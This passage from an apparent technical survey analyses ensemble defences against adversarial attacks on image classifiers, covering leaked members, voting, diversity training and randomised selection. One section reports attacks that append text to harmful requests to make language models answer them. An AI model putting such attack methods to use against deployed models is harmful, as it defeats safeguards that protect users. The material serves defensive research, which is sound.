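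Four members trained together did no better than two against 20 steps of PGD. Grefenstette and colleagues then attacked the four with a loss based on logits, to rule out gradient masking by the averaged probabilities, and kept doubling the number of steps until accuracy stopped falling. The ensemble's final accuracy was 49.7%, or 48.7% when they combined the members by averaging logits instead. The choice between these two rules therefore matters little when the attacker knows everything, unlike in the five-member example with one known member.

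The four members were poor classifiers on their own, with accuracies from 49.0% to 79.1% without an attack and from 23.7% to 43.9% when the attacker targeted each one separately. Grefenstette and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that each member is more confident on the images where it is robust and therefore counts for more in the average when it is right. A vote would ignore these differences in confidence. A system that used one of these members at a time would be only about 65% accurate even without an attack, so joint training doesn't suit every way of using an ensemble.

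These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because AutoAttack appeared two years later and the best single models are now far more robust at the same budget. More recent tests of ensemble size have also had mixed results. In *Revisiting Ensembles in an Adversarial Context* (2020), eight models trained against a budget of 0.22 matched the robust accuracy of one trained against 0.5, with 6.4% higher accuracy on clean images. *Ensemble-in-One* (2021) found that ensembles trained with DVERGE became more robust as they grew, but so did their individual members, which suggests that part of the benefit came from the training. Memory use grew in proportion to the number of members.

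Some of this benefit held up under Yu and colleagues' MORA attack. At a budget of 0.01, an ensemble of eight DVERGE members kept about 16 points more accuracy than one of five, but at 0.03 the attack defeated both almost completely. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* reports that adding a fifth member hardly changed the accuracy of an ensemble that always used all its members, but helped one that chose members at random.

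Few experiments hold the number of known members fixed while the ensemble grows. *Robust Ensemble Model Training via Random Layer Sampling Against Adversarial Attack* (2020) comes close. It builds ensembles of three and five separately trained ResNet-50 networks, makes adversarial examples from one member and tests the ensemble on them. The larger ensemble was more robust, as the voting model predicts for m = 1. Two sizes are too few to show when adding members stops helping.

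### Refusing to answer when members disagree

A system can decline to classify some inputs. *Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification* (Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) proposed leaving gaps between the classes. If an image falls into a gap, the system returns "do not know" and treats the image as a possible attack. An attacker then has to push the image across the whole gap, which takes a larger change than crossing a single boundary.

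One network can create such gaps by answering only when its highest probability passes a threshold. This was a weak defence on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, even at a threshold of 0.99. An attacker can also aim for high confidence. Mahmood and colleagues therefore used several networks. They found that different architectures alone gave little security, so they also made simple changes to the input image. The later version of this defence, called barrier zones, can require all the networks to name the same class.

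With this unanimity, the known members cannot outvote the hidden ones, because a wrong answer requires every hidden member to make the same mistake. But a single dissenting member also blocks a correct answer. The next table covers nine members, three of them known and fooled, and varies how many must agree. It assumes that there are two classes, that each member is right on 95% of clean images, and that members make mistakes independently.

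| Members that must agree | Clean images answered correctly | Attack causes a wrong answer, t = 0.1 | Attack causes a wrong answer, t = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | over 99.9% | 11% | 77% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 1.6% | 46% |
| 8 | 92.9% | 0.006% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 63.0% | 0.0001% | 0.4% |

Requiring eight votes instead of nine preserves most of the protection and rejects far fewer clean images. Real members tend to make mistakes on the same difficult images, so requiring unanimity would probably lower accuracy by less than 37 points. The same correlation would make wrong answers more common under attack. At t = 0.4 and r = 0.2, a unanimous system would give a wrong answer on 8.3% of attacked images.

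An attacker may also be satisfied with a rejection, for example to stop a scanner from working. Under unanimity, one known member is enough to force a rejection. The three known members in the table can do so whenever eight or nine votes are required, even if the attacker fools no other member. To resist this as well, the system must be able to answer without the known members, so it can require at most n − m votes. It must also require more than m votes, or the known members could decide the answer alone. Both conditions can hold only if the known members are a minority.

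Published tests count a rejected attack as a success for the defender. On that basis, Mahmood and colleagues reduced the success rate of attacks to 7% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on Fashion-MNIST, while accuracy on clean images fell by 11 to 18 points. *Besting the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) compared barrier zones with ten other defences under 14 attacks and found that barrier zones had the highest robust accuracy, above 85%. In *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), eight networks were 80.9 points more accurate on Fashion-MNIST than an undefended model under the strongest version of an attack that trains a substitute model.

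To weigh robustness against lost accuracy, Mahmood and colleagues use the measure

δ = p − p_d(1 − α)

where p is the accuracy of an undefended model on clean images, p_d is the defended system's accuracy on clean images and α is the attack's success rate. A smaller δ is better. With p = 0.95, p_d = 0.80 and α = 0.1, for example, δ is 0.23. This treats every input as an attack. If only some inputs are attacks, and attacks always fool the undefended model, the defence in this example pays off once attacks exceed about 17% of inputs. That calculation treats a rejection of a clean image as an error, which is too harsh if a person can look at the rejected image.

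Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, tested classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. In their scenario, an attacker who controls a ballot printer adds faint noise to candidate A's empty bubbles so that the machine reads them as filled. The machine then finds two marks on ballots for candidate B, and election officials may discard those votes.

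Acharya and colleagues measured how well attacks transferred between eight classifiers and chose a pair with low transfer, a vision transformer and a spiking network, for a barrier zone. ADBA, an attack that uses only the classifier's yes-or-no answers, reduced each of the two to about 49% accuracy at a budget of 16/255. It never got a wrong answer from the pair, or from any of seven other barrier zones with two to six members. Two members already gave a perfect result, so this test cannot show whether more would have helped.

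The pair's reported 100% accuracy on clean images presumably leaves out rejected images or counts them as correct. Under unanimity both members must be right, and the spiking network alone was right on 99.29% of the validation images. If that accuracy is typical, the pair would have rejected or misclassified at least 76 of the 10,652 images. That is a small burden for election staff, but an attacker with the printer could increase it by deliberately causing rejections.

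All these tests kept every member's parameters secret. A natural next experiment would be to test a barrier zone with one or more known members, because only the hidden members would protect against wrong answers, and they would not prevent forced rejections.

### What extra members reveal about the training data

Companies often already have spare models they could add to an ensemble, because a search for a good model produces many that are almost equally accurate. Statisticians call the collection of all such models a Rashomon set. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set* studies these sets mainly with small decision trees, which classify a person or a loan with a few yes-or-no questions. For each of six datasets, it lists between about 100,000 and 1.5 million near-optimal trees, attacks the best one, and tests the others on the data altered by that attack.

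Trees that disagreed more often with the best tree on ordinary data usually resisted the attack better, with a rank correlation above 0.7 on four of the six datasets. One model can resist an attack better than another only if the two disagree on some of the attacked inputs. If they disagree on 10% of them, their error rates across all the attacked inputs can differ by at most 10 points. But models that disagree often can still share a weakness. For example, two linear models with parallel boundaries can disagree on many inputs even though the same direction of change fools both.

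Attacks transferred between the ten image classifiers mentioned earlier more than the paper suggests when it calls the transfer poor. The classifiers share one transformer and differ only in the parts added to it. Without an attack, their average accuracy was 97.3%. PGD with a budget of 8/255 reduced the attacked classifier's accuracy to 44.0% and that of the other nine to 61.7%, so the other nine lost about two-thirds as much accuracy as the attacked one. Their loss corresponds to a t of about 0.37. At that value, a vote of nine members, three of them known to the attacker, would fail on about 71% of images if failures were independent.

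The paper also attacks up to ten trees at once, choosing trees that differ as much as possible. As it targets more trees, the accuracy of the best, average and worst trees rises, because few changes fool all of them. But an attacker needs to fool only six of ten trees to win a majority vote, so this test probably understates how much the extra trees help an attacker.

Each additional tree also reveals more about the training data. In a separate experiment, trees were trained on 100 records each, and an algorithm tried to reconstruct those records from up to 200 trees. Its errors decreased as it received more trees, and did so faster when the trees differed from one another than when they were near-copies of the best one. Diversity therefore makes attacks transfer less well, but it also lets an attacker learn more about the training data from the known members. The evidence is weaker for neural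 networks, where the risk that an outsider could tell whether a record was in the training data did not always rise with the number of models.

The paper measures robustness here as the accuracy of whichever tree in the group best resists an attack on the optimal tree. On some datasets, this accuracy levelled off early, at around 4 trees for credit risk, 7 for criminal records and 12 for diabetes. A privacy rule that let reconstruction error fall at most 35% below a baseline allowed 6, 2 and 120 trees respectively, so robustness and privacy conflicted only on the criminal records.

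Reconstructed data can help an attacker train substitutes for the hidden members, which would raise t. How much data leaks depends on how many members leak, and a larger ensemble has more members that could leak. In the earlier example of separate servers, each with a 10% risk of a break-in, going from 5 members to 15 raises the chance of losing at least one from 41% to 79%, but lowers the chance of losing a majority from 0.86% to 0.003%.

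## Training members to have different weaknesses

An attack on the known members also fools a hidden member with probability t. In the voting example with nine members, three of them known, lowering t from 0.4 to 0.1 helped more than adding 22 members. Ordinary training does little to lower t, because networks that learn from the same images tend to pick up the same patterns. Several research groups have therefore trained members together, adding a term to the training objective that rewards diversity. They disagree about what should be diverse, and their main tests assume an attacker who knows every member or none.

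### Three meanings of diversity

Suppose two members each give the correct class, cat, a probability of 0.7, but one gives most of the rest to dog and the other to ship. Their outputs differ, but a single change to the photograph could lower both cat scores so that one answers "dog" and the other "ship". Their disagreement helps a system that takes a vote, but it doesn't protect a hidden member that answers alone.

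Diversity can also mean that the members' input gradients point in different directions. This reliably limits the transfer of attacks between members only near the original image, because the gradients change as the input moves away from it.

A hidden member's robustness depends on whether images that fool the known members also fool it. Two members are diverse in this sense if they fail on different inputs, even if their outputs and gradients look similar. The overlap in failures is t, so training that reduces it directly reduces the damage from a partial leak. But measuring the overlap requires choosing an attack, and a better attack may find shared failures that a weaker one missed.

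### Different outputs: ADP

Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), the method of Pang and colleagues, trains members to agree on the correct class and disagree about the wrong ones. For each training image, it does the following:

1. It takes each member's list of probabilities, deletes the correct class and scales the remaining list to length 1.
2. It computes V², the squared volume that these lists span. V² is 1 if the lists are all perpendicular and 0 if one of them is a combination of the others.
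3. It computes the entropy H of the members' average prediction F, which is higher the more evenly F spreads its probability.
4. It adjusts all the members to minimise

Σ Lₖ − α · H(F) − β · log V²

where Lₖ is member k's ordinary loss. Pang and colleagues used α = 2 and β = 0.5. With two members, V² is 1 minus the squared cosine between the lists. If there are three wrong classes and the members give them (0.2, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0.2), the cosine is 0.2 and V² is 0.96. If both members give (0.2, 0.1, 0), V² is 0.

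The volume term has no effect on its own. Pang and colleagues proved that without the entropy term (α = 0), the best solution is for every member to give the correct class a probability of 1, which leaves no probability on the wrong classes to diversify. The entropy term makes the members give the wrong classes some probability. In the best solution for three members on CIFAR-10, each member spreads this probability over three of the nine wrong classes, and no two members share a class. The method is called adaptive because this split can change from image to image.

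This solution leaves the correct class with only a small lead if an attacker learns one member's parameters. By Pang and colleagues' formula, with α = 2, each of the three members gives the correct class a probability of only about 0.59 and each of its own three wrong classes about 0.14. An attacker who knows one member can make it put all its probability on a wrong class to which a hidden member already gives 0.14. The average is then 0.392 for the correct class and 0.379 for the wrong one, before counting any effect of the attack on the hidden members. If the hidden members had instead given the correct class 0.99, the averages would be 0.66 and about 0.34. Real networks may stay well short of the theoretical optimum, but the entropy term pushes them towards it.

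ADP slightly lowered the ensemble's error rate on clean CIFAR-10 images, from 6.78% to 6.56%, but raised the individual members' error rates from 8.3–8.7% to 9.3–9.9%. The apparent gain in robustness was much larger. When the attacker knew every member and had a perturbation budget of 0.01, the ADP ensemble kept 48.4% accuracy under ten steps of PGD, compared with 23.4% for an ordinary ensemble.

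Tramèr and colleagues doubted this result because ADP's reported accuracy at a budget of 0.02 (30.4%) was higher than an adversarially trained model's (27.8%), and because ten steps are too few for PGD to converge. They tested the released models with an attack they strengthened in stages.

| Attack at ε = 0.01 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| As published | 48 |
| Steps three times as large | 26 |
| 50 steps | 20 |
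| 250 steps | 10 |
| Three attempts per image | 7 |
| Adding the Brendel and Bethge attack | 5 |
| Repeating that attack | 0 |

The Brendel and Bethge attack starts at a badly distorted image that the ensemble already misclassifies and moves along the boundary between classes towards the original.

Other ways of making members different did no better. One ensemble had each member divide the classes into two groups in a different way, then decoded their answers like an error-correcting code. Its reported accuracy was 57% at a budget of 0.031, but Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to below 5%. EMPIR, a vote among three networks that compute with different numerical precision, fell to 1.5% accuracy at the same budget under PGD on the members' averaged probabilities. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) had already found that combinations of weak defences were not significantly harder to defeat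 than the individual defences.

None of this shows what happens when only some members' parameters leak. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) attacked each of three ADP members with a perturbation budget of 0.03, and 60% to 70% of the attacks transferred to the other two. At a rate of 65%, a majority vote of three with one known member would fail about 88% of the time, if the two hidden members fail independently and all members that fail choose the same wrong class.

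ADP retains a small advantage over ordinary training at very small perturbation budgets. Against outsiders who craft attacks on substitute models, an ensemble of three ADP members kept 20.9% accuracy at a budget of 0.01, compared with 9.6% for an ordinary ensemble. At 0.03, both had 0% accuracy.

### Different gradients: GAL and TRS

GAL, from *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019), penalises similar gradients. It adds this term to the training objective, where gᵢ is the gradient of member i's loss with respect to the input:

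log Σ exp(cos(gᵢ, gⱼ))

The sum runs over all pairs of members, and the exponential gives the most similar pair the most influence. With two members, the term is lowest when the gradients point in opposite directions, so that a small input change that raises one member's loss lowers the other's. Larger ensembles cannot get close to this because the average cosine between pairs of n gradients cannot fall below −1/(n − 1), which is −0.5 for three members and −0.14 for eight. A related method, joint gradient phase and magnitude regularisation (GPMR), controls the gradients' lengths as well as the angles between them.

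Yang and colleagues tested three ensemble members trained with GAL and found that more than 80% of attacks transferred between the first and the second. An attacker who knew the parameters of either one would have little trouble fooling the other.

*TRS* (2021) explains how members with dissimilar gradients can still share weaknesses. A model is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β for each unit of distance the input moves. If the attacker moves the input a distance ε along the known member's gradient, and a β-smooth hidden member's gradient starts out perpendicular to that direction, the hidden member's loss can still rise by up to ½βε² because its gradient may turn along the way. When the hidden member's gradient has length 1 and ε is 1, a white-box step would raise its loss by about 1. The transferred step can raise it by at most 0.1 if β is 0.2, but by as much as 1.5 if β is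 3.

The paper turns this into an upper bound on the probability that two models both classify an input correctly and then both give the attacker's chosen class for the altered version:

P ≤ (ξ₁ + ξ₂) / [ℓ − εB · (1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the two models' average losses on ordinary inputs.
- ℓ is the lowest loss that either model has for the attacker's chosen class on any unaltered input.
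- B is the maximum length of either model's gradient.
- S is the highest cosine between the two gradients, over all inputs and classes.
- ε is an ℓ₂ budget, small enough to keep the denominator positive.

With ξ₁ = ξ₂ = 0.1, ℓ = 4, B = 2, ε = 0.5 and β = 1, the bound is 11.4% if the gradients can be identical (S = 1). Making them perpendicular everywhere (S = 0) lowers it only to 9.8%, while halving B and leaving S at 1 lowers it to 7.3%. With perpendicular gradients, B = 2 and β = 6, the bound is 25.2%, more than twice as high as for the smoother models (β = 1) with identical gradients.

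The square root comes from the angle between the two models' gradients. If the cosine between the gradients is at most S, no single change to the input can have a cosine above √((1 + S)/2) with both. For perpendicular gradients this limit is 0.71, which an attacker who knows both models reaches by moving in the direction halfway between them. In that case, an attacker who knows only one model's gradient would follow it and, to a first approximation, have no effect on the hidden model. The bound therefore holds for an attacker who knows both models, but it does not measure how much protection comes from hiding one of them.

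*Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) pointed out that earlier diversity defences such as ADP came without any certificate. The bound in *TRS* shows what to train for, but it doesn't supply a practical certificate either, because S, B and β are maxima over all possible inputs, which nobody can measure by testing a large network on examples.

The resulting method, transferability-reduced smooth training (TRS), treats each pair of members as follows:

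1. It computes both gradients at a training image and penalises the absolute value of their cosine. The penalty is lowest for perpendicular gradients, whereas GAL rewards opposite ones.
2. It searches the neighbourhood of the image, using six steps of PGD, for the point where the two gradients are longest.
3. It penalises the gradients' lengths at that point. Penalising β directly is difficult, and short gradients throughout a neighbourhood tend to go with a smooth loss.

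The full objective is

(1/n) · Σ Lₖ + average over pairs of [λ₁ · |cos(gᵢ, gⱼ)| + λ₂ · max(‖gᵢ‖ + ‖gⱼ‖)]

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties. The neighbourhood grows as training proceeds.

The next table gives results from *TRS* on CIFAR-10, with all members known, 50 steps of PGD and a budget of 0.01.

| Training | Accuracy under attack (%) | Seconds per training epoch |
|---|---|---|
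| ADP | 9.0 | 33 |
| GAL | 8.3 | 139 |
| DVERGE | 37.1 | 350 |
| TRS, gradient similarity only | 0.0 | – |
| TRS, lengths penalised only at the training image | 15.7 | – |
| TRS, complete | 50.5 | 1,292 |

The gradient-similarity penalty did not help without the smoothness penalty. Training with both penalties took almost four times as long as DVERGE and about 39 times as long as ADP, or roughly three days for 200 epochs on one graphics card. Of the ensembles that *TRS* compared at a budget of 0.04, only DVERGE and TRS had low transfer between members. Transfer stayed high in GAL, even though GAL also penalises gradient similarity.

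TRS's figure may be hard to reproduce. When Yu and colleagues, who introduced the MORA attack, retrained TRS with five members, its accuracy under PGD was only 15.91% at the same budget. TRS has several settings to tune, and different choices may explain much of the gap. DVERGE's result is more consistent, as Yang and colleagues' own figure for three members was 37.4%.

### Different failures: DVERGE

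DVERGE is based on the idea that image classifiers rely heavily on "non-robust features", patterns that predict the class well but that people don't notice and a little noise can disturb. Networks trained on the same images tend to use the same non-robust features, so an attack that disturbs them fools all the networks. Adversarial training makes a network stop using these features, which lowers its accuracy. DVERGE lets each member keep some of them but trains the members to rely on different ones.

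Training begins with members that have already learnt the task in the ordinary way. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick two random training images, for example a dog x and a ship xₛ, and a layer of the network. The layer changes once per epoch.
2. For each member j, use ten steps of PGD to find an image zⱼ that stays within ε of the ship but produces nearly the same values as the dog in that layer of member j. People still see a ship, but member j will probably answer "dog".
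3. Train every other member i to classify zⱼ as a ship.

Member i's objective is therefore to minimise

Σ L(fᵢ(zⱼ), yₛ)

over all j other than i, where fᵢ is member i's output and yₛ is the label "ship". Yang and colleagues first considered rewarding member i for every failure to see a dog in zⱼ, but that reward has no upper limit and could make training diverge. They also dropped the loss on clean images, since zⱼ is so close to a clean ship.

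A DVERGE member never trains on attacks against itself, so it stays easy to fool if its own parameters leak. In return, it keeps most of its accuracy on clean images. Five DVERGE members together classified 91.9% of these images correctly, compared with 78.6% for five adversarially trained members.

To measure transfer, Yang and colleagues took 1,000 test images that all the members classified correctly, attacked one member using 50 steps of PGD with five random starts and a perturbation budget of 0.03, and tested the other members on the resulting images.

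| Three-member ensemble | Attacks that also fooled another member |
|---|---|
| ADP | 60–70% |
| GAL | over 80% between two of the members |
| DVERGE | 3–6% |

At a transfer rate of 5%, a three-member vote with one known member would fail about 10% of the time, compared with 88% for ADP under the same assumptions. This is the most direct evidence that training can limit the damage from a partial leak. It probably overstates the protection, though, because plain PGD on one member isn't designed to transfer to the others. An attacker could instead use a method that is, such as the common-weakness attack.

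The low rates also don't hold for every pair in larger ensembles. In one ensemble of five, 79% of attacks on the second member fooled the fourth, and 48% of attacks on the fourth fooled the second. Yang and colleagues left the cause to future work. If the thief has the second member, and the other three hidden members each fail 5% of the time, a vote of all five would fail on about 11% of images. If the fourth member also failed only 5% of the time, the vote would fail on 1.4%. If the company deployed only the fourth member, 79% of the attacks would succeed.

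This ensemble was trained with ε = 0.07 in step 2. Yang and colleagues preferred 0.05 for five members because it gave lower transfer. But the ensemble trained at 0.07 was more robust against outsiders with substitute models, with 66.5% accuracy instead of 57.2%. A company that tuned its ensemble only against outsiders would therefore have chosen the setting with the worst insider leak. The choice of layer involves a similar conflict. Matching only deep layers in step 2 reduced transfer between members, but matching early layers made each member more robust by itself and improved the ensemble's overall results.

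An attacker who knows that a company uses DVERGE can also train their own DVERGE ensemble and attack it. The table gives accuracy in percent at a budget of 0.03.

| Ensemble | No attack | Attack on ordinary substitutes | Attack on substitutes trained the same way | All members known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVERGE, 3 members | 91.3 | 51.0 | 23.8 | 2.2 |
| DVERGE, 5 members | 91.9 | 55.0 | 26.7 | 5.2 |
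| DVERGE, 8 members | 91.1 | 65.0 | 32.0 | 10.7 |
| GAL, 8 members | 92.4 | 21.7 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| ADP, 8 members | 93.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

(In the two substitute columns, an image counts as correctly classified only if the ensemble resists all 30 altered versions of it.)

An attacker who has stolen some members can still train substitutes, so the best attack leaves eight DVERGE members at most 32% accurate, however many of them are known. Here, knowing the training method lowers accuracy by 33 points, and also knowing all the parameters can lower it by at most another 32. Substitutes work even though attacks transfer poorly between the members of one ensemble. DVERGE trains each member to avoid the weaknesses of the others in its ensemble, but a member of the attacker's ensemble may well end up with the same weaknesses as one of the company's.

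At the smaller budget of 0.01, an ensemble of eight kept 77.7% accuracy against substitutes trained the same way and 56.5% when the attacker knew everything, so hiding members helps more when the attacker can change the input very little. Yang and colleagues ran the attacks for up to 1,000 steps, and accuracy fell by no more than 1.2 points, which rules out the mistake in ADP's evaluation. But MORA lowered the white-box figures further.

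### Adding adversarial training

Yang and colleagues also added an adversarial-training term to DVERGE's objective. For eight members and a budget of 0.03, the results were as follows.

| Training | No attack (%) | Attack on ordinary substitutes (%) | All members known (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVERGE | 91.1 | 65.0 | 10.7 |
| Adversarial | 79.4 | 74.9 | 48.9 |
| Both | 85.0 | 76.8 | 40.8 |

Adding DVERGE to adversarial training improved accuracy on clean images and against outsiders, but lowered it by eight points against attackers who knew every member. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to limited capacity, since a network that learns more non-robust features has less room for robust ones. If the only possibilities were no leak and a complete leak, the combination would have higher expected accuracy under attack than adversarial training alone as long as the chance of a complete leak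 was below 19%. Partial leaks should favour the combination more than complete ones do, because its members share fewer weaknesses, but these experiments didn't test that.

The ratio between the two terms also matters. Adding members strengthens the DVERGE term because each member trains on attacks against more of the others. This may be why the combined ensemble's robustness to a complete leak fell from 44.1% with three members to 40.8% with eight. Lowering the weight of the DVERGE term recovered some of the lost robustness at large budgets.

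iGAT, the method of *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023), divides the work of adversarial training between members. It takes adversarial examples that are hard for the whole ensemble and assigns them to different members to learn from. This targets the combined answer. DVERGE's objective is closer to the problem of a partial leak, because its training images come from attacks on one member and the others have to resist them.

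### How many attacks it takes to break a pool

Transfer rates compare members two at a time and can miss larger groups with a common weakness. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure for a whole pool of M models. They count the fewest altered versions of an input that together fool a chosen share of the pool, and divide by M:

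SAR = (1/M) · min |V|, such that the inputs in V together fool at least (1 − δ)M models

SAR stands for systemic adversarial robustness, and δ is the share of models that the attacker does not need to fool. Suppose that, in a pool of five models, one altered image fools models 1, 2 and 3, another fools 3 and 4, a third fools only 5, and no other image does better. The attacker needs one image to fool 60% of the pool (SAR = 0.2), two to fool 80% (0.4), and three to fool the whole pool (0.6). A low SAR means that the same images fool many of the models.

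Finding the true minimum is a version of the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate it greedily:

1. Run a joint attack on all the models that no earlier image has fooled.
2. Record which of them the new image fools, and remove those from the list.
3. If the image fools none, attack one remaining model by itself. If that fails too, set this model aside.
4. Repeat until the images have fooled the required share. If they never do, set SAR to 1.

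Let k* be the true minimum, k the greedy count and τ the number of models to fool. If every joint attack fools at least a fraction α of the models that the best possible image would fool, then

k* ≤ k ≤ (1 + (ln τ)/α) · k*

For 17 models out of 20, the greedy count can be up to 3.8 times too high with perfect attacks (α = 1) and up to 6.7 times too high with α = 0.5. Nobody knows α for a real attack, so a pool can get a high score because the attack was weak, as ADP did.

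Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues built three pools of 20 classifiers for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The networks in the first pool differed only in their random starting weights. The second pool also varied the training data, the random distortions of the images and the regularisation. The third varied the design as well, with 16 convolutional networks of several kinds and four simple fully connected ones. At a budget of 0.05, the third pool had a substantially higher SAR than the other two, and its SAR stayed higher at larger budgets.

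This fits the expectation that different designs lead to different failures, but the third pool was also more accurate, averaging 99.2% compared with 98.0% and 98.3% for the other two. Convolutional networks may be harder to fool on this task. SAR doesn't separate the two explanations, because a pool of identical models that no attack can fool also scores 1.

The next experiment kept the models' designs fixed. A teacher network labelled 240,000 more images of digits, and the 20 networks in the most varied pool trained on those labels. Afterwards, far fewer distinct images were enough to fool 85% of the pool, although attacks on individual networks succeeded about as often as before. Learning from the same teacher had made the networks' failures more similar.

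Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then tested language models by adding text to harmful requests. An attack succeeded if the model gave a harmful answer. They fine-tuned two pools on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and then on reasoning from a Claude Opus model. The table gives the average number of distinct attacks needed to compromise every model in the pool. A request that never compromised them all counts as one attack per model.

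| Pool | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 models (Qwen and Llama) | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| 8 models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

Some of this decline may not come from shared weaknesses. The six original models were base models without safety training, and fine-tuning may have made them better at answering all kinds of requests, including harmful ones. In a separate pool of ten small models, individual robustness fell by 5.3% while SAR for 85% of the pool fell by 15.0%, so weaker individual models probably explain only part of the change.

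SAR measures something slightly different from the risk to a partly leaked ensemble. The joint attack uses the parameters of every model in the pool, so a low score means that some inputs fool many members at once. An attacker who has only one member must still find such an input without the others' gradients. The score also allows a different input for each group of models. That suits a company that gives each customer one member, but an attack on a vote must fool a majority with a single input.

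The finding about teachers matters more in practice, because fine-tuning several models on one strong teacher model's answers is a cheap way to build an ensemble, and it can make the members easier to break with the same attack. A company that tests each member separately would see little sign of this shared weakness.

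## Choosing at random which members answer

Members that fail on different inputs help a majority vote only if the attack fails to fool most of them. A randomised ensemble picks one member to answer each query, so each member the attack fails to fool slightly raises the chance of a correct answer, and the ensemble needs no more computation than a single model. The attacker may know how likely each member is to be picked, but not which one will be.

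### Selection as a game

The draw can be treated as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The defender chooses probabilities α₁ to αₙ that add up to 1, and the attacker chooses a change δ within the budget. As Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, point out, all that matters about δ for a given image is which members it fools. If uᵢ is 1 when δ fools member i and 0 when it doesn't, the system answers wrongly with probability

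Σ αᵢuᵢ

If no single change fools more than k of the n members, drawing each member with equal probability keeps the chance that a change fools the drawn member at or below k/n, whatever the attacker knows. Finding k is difficult because a failed search for a change that fools more members doesn't prove that none exists.

Take two members, A and B, and an image for which one change fools only A, another fools only B, and none fools both.

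| Attacker's change | A answers | B answers |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at A | wrong | right |
| Aimed at B | right | wrong |

A defender who always uses member A always loses. If the defender instead picks A with probability α, an attacker who knows both members attacks the one used more often and wins with probability max(α, 1 − α). The defender's best choice is therefore α = ½.

Suppose that only A's parameters have leaked, and that over many images a change aimed at one member also fools the other with probability t = 0.1. If A answers 20% of the time, an attacker who knew both members' parameters would aim at B and succeed 82% of the time. An attacker with only A's parameters has to aim at A, and succeeds 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28% of the time. A defender who knew that A had leaked would stop using it, which would cut this to 10%. A defender who doesn't know which member leaked has to guard against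 both cases, and can do no better than choosing each member half the time, which lets the attacker succeed 55% of the time.

If each of the n members is equally likely to be chosen and the attacker knows and fools m of them, the attack succeeds with probability (m + (n − m)t)/n, where t is the probability that it fools a hidden member. The table compares this probability with the attack's success rate against a majority vote, using five members and t = 0.1. It assumes that there are two classes and that hidden members fail independently.

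| Known members | Random draw | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 5% |
| 2 | 46% | 27% |
| 3 | 64% | 100% |
| 4 | 82% | 100% |

Majority voting is more robust than a random draw until the attacker knows a majority of the members, and then it fails completely, while the random draw gets worse by the same amount with each leaked member. The vote's advantage when few members are known depends on low transfer. At t = 0.4, an attacker who knows one member succeeds 52% of the time under either rule.

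These figures cover a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of q attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^q. At 25% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in eight is 1 − 0.75⁸, or 0.90. The attacker can resubmit the same image until a draw favours them, whereas a fixed vote would return the same answer every time. Random selection is therefore a poor fit for an upload filter that lets people retry freely. It suits a system that the attacker has to fool every time, because the chance of fooling eight video frames in a row at 25% per draw is one in 65,536.

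### Why a mixture can beat a fixed classifier

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) gives a theoretical argument for randomising. It studies a game in which the attacker incurs a small penalty, either for each input moved or for the distance moved. The paper proves that this game has no pure Nash equilibrium, meaning no pair of fixed choices that both sides would want to keep. Once the defender adapts to the best attack, a different attack becomes the best, so no fixed classifier is ideal against every attack.

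They also proved that any fixed classifier h₁ can be improved by mixing it with h₂, the classifier that copes best with the best attack on h₁. A system that randomly uses h₂ some of the time has a lower worst-case risk than h₁ alone, provided that h₁ gets enough of the weight. In one of their drawings, an attacker can fool a classifier on eight points. Adversarial training protects five of these but exposes four others, which leaves seven. An equal mixture makes six of the old attacks work only half the time and adds three new ones that also work half the time, so the expected number of successful attacks is 8 − 3 + 1.5 = 6.5. The theorem covers two classes and an attacker who doesn't randomise, and it gives no minimum size for the gain.

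In boosted adversarial training (BAT), Pinot and colleagues trained one network adversarially and a second on adversarial examples made from the first, then chose between them at random, using the second with a probability of 20%. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.031, the pair kept 55% accuracy, against 42% for an adversarially trained network alone. They tested the pair with a version of PGD adapted to the mixture, which used the exact drawing probabilities and was the recommended way to attack a randomised defence at the time.

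### Attacking the members instead of their average

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that this test was too weak, because PGD on the members' average loss can miss an attack that exists. Suppose two linear members each have a lead of 0.9, their gradients are perpendicular and have length 1, and the ℓ₂ budget is 1. A full step straight towards either member's boundary fools that member, which lowers the system's accuracy to 50%. But the average loss is highest halfway between the two directions (0.60, compared with 0.54 for a step towards one member). A step in that direction lowers each lead by only 0.71, so both members stay right and the system appears 100% accurate under PGD.

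PGD here in effect attacks an averaged classifier that the system never uses. Training members to have dissimilar gradients, as GAL and TRS do, makes PGD more likely to fail this way, so such training can raise a randomised ensemble's measured robustness without making the ensemble harder to fool.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC, works on the members one at a time:

1. Order the members from the most to the least frequently drawn, and start from the unchanged image.
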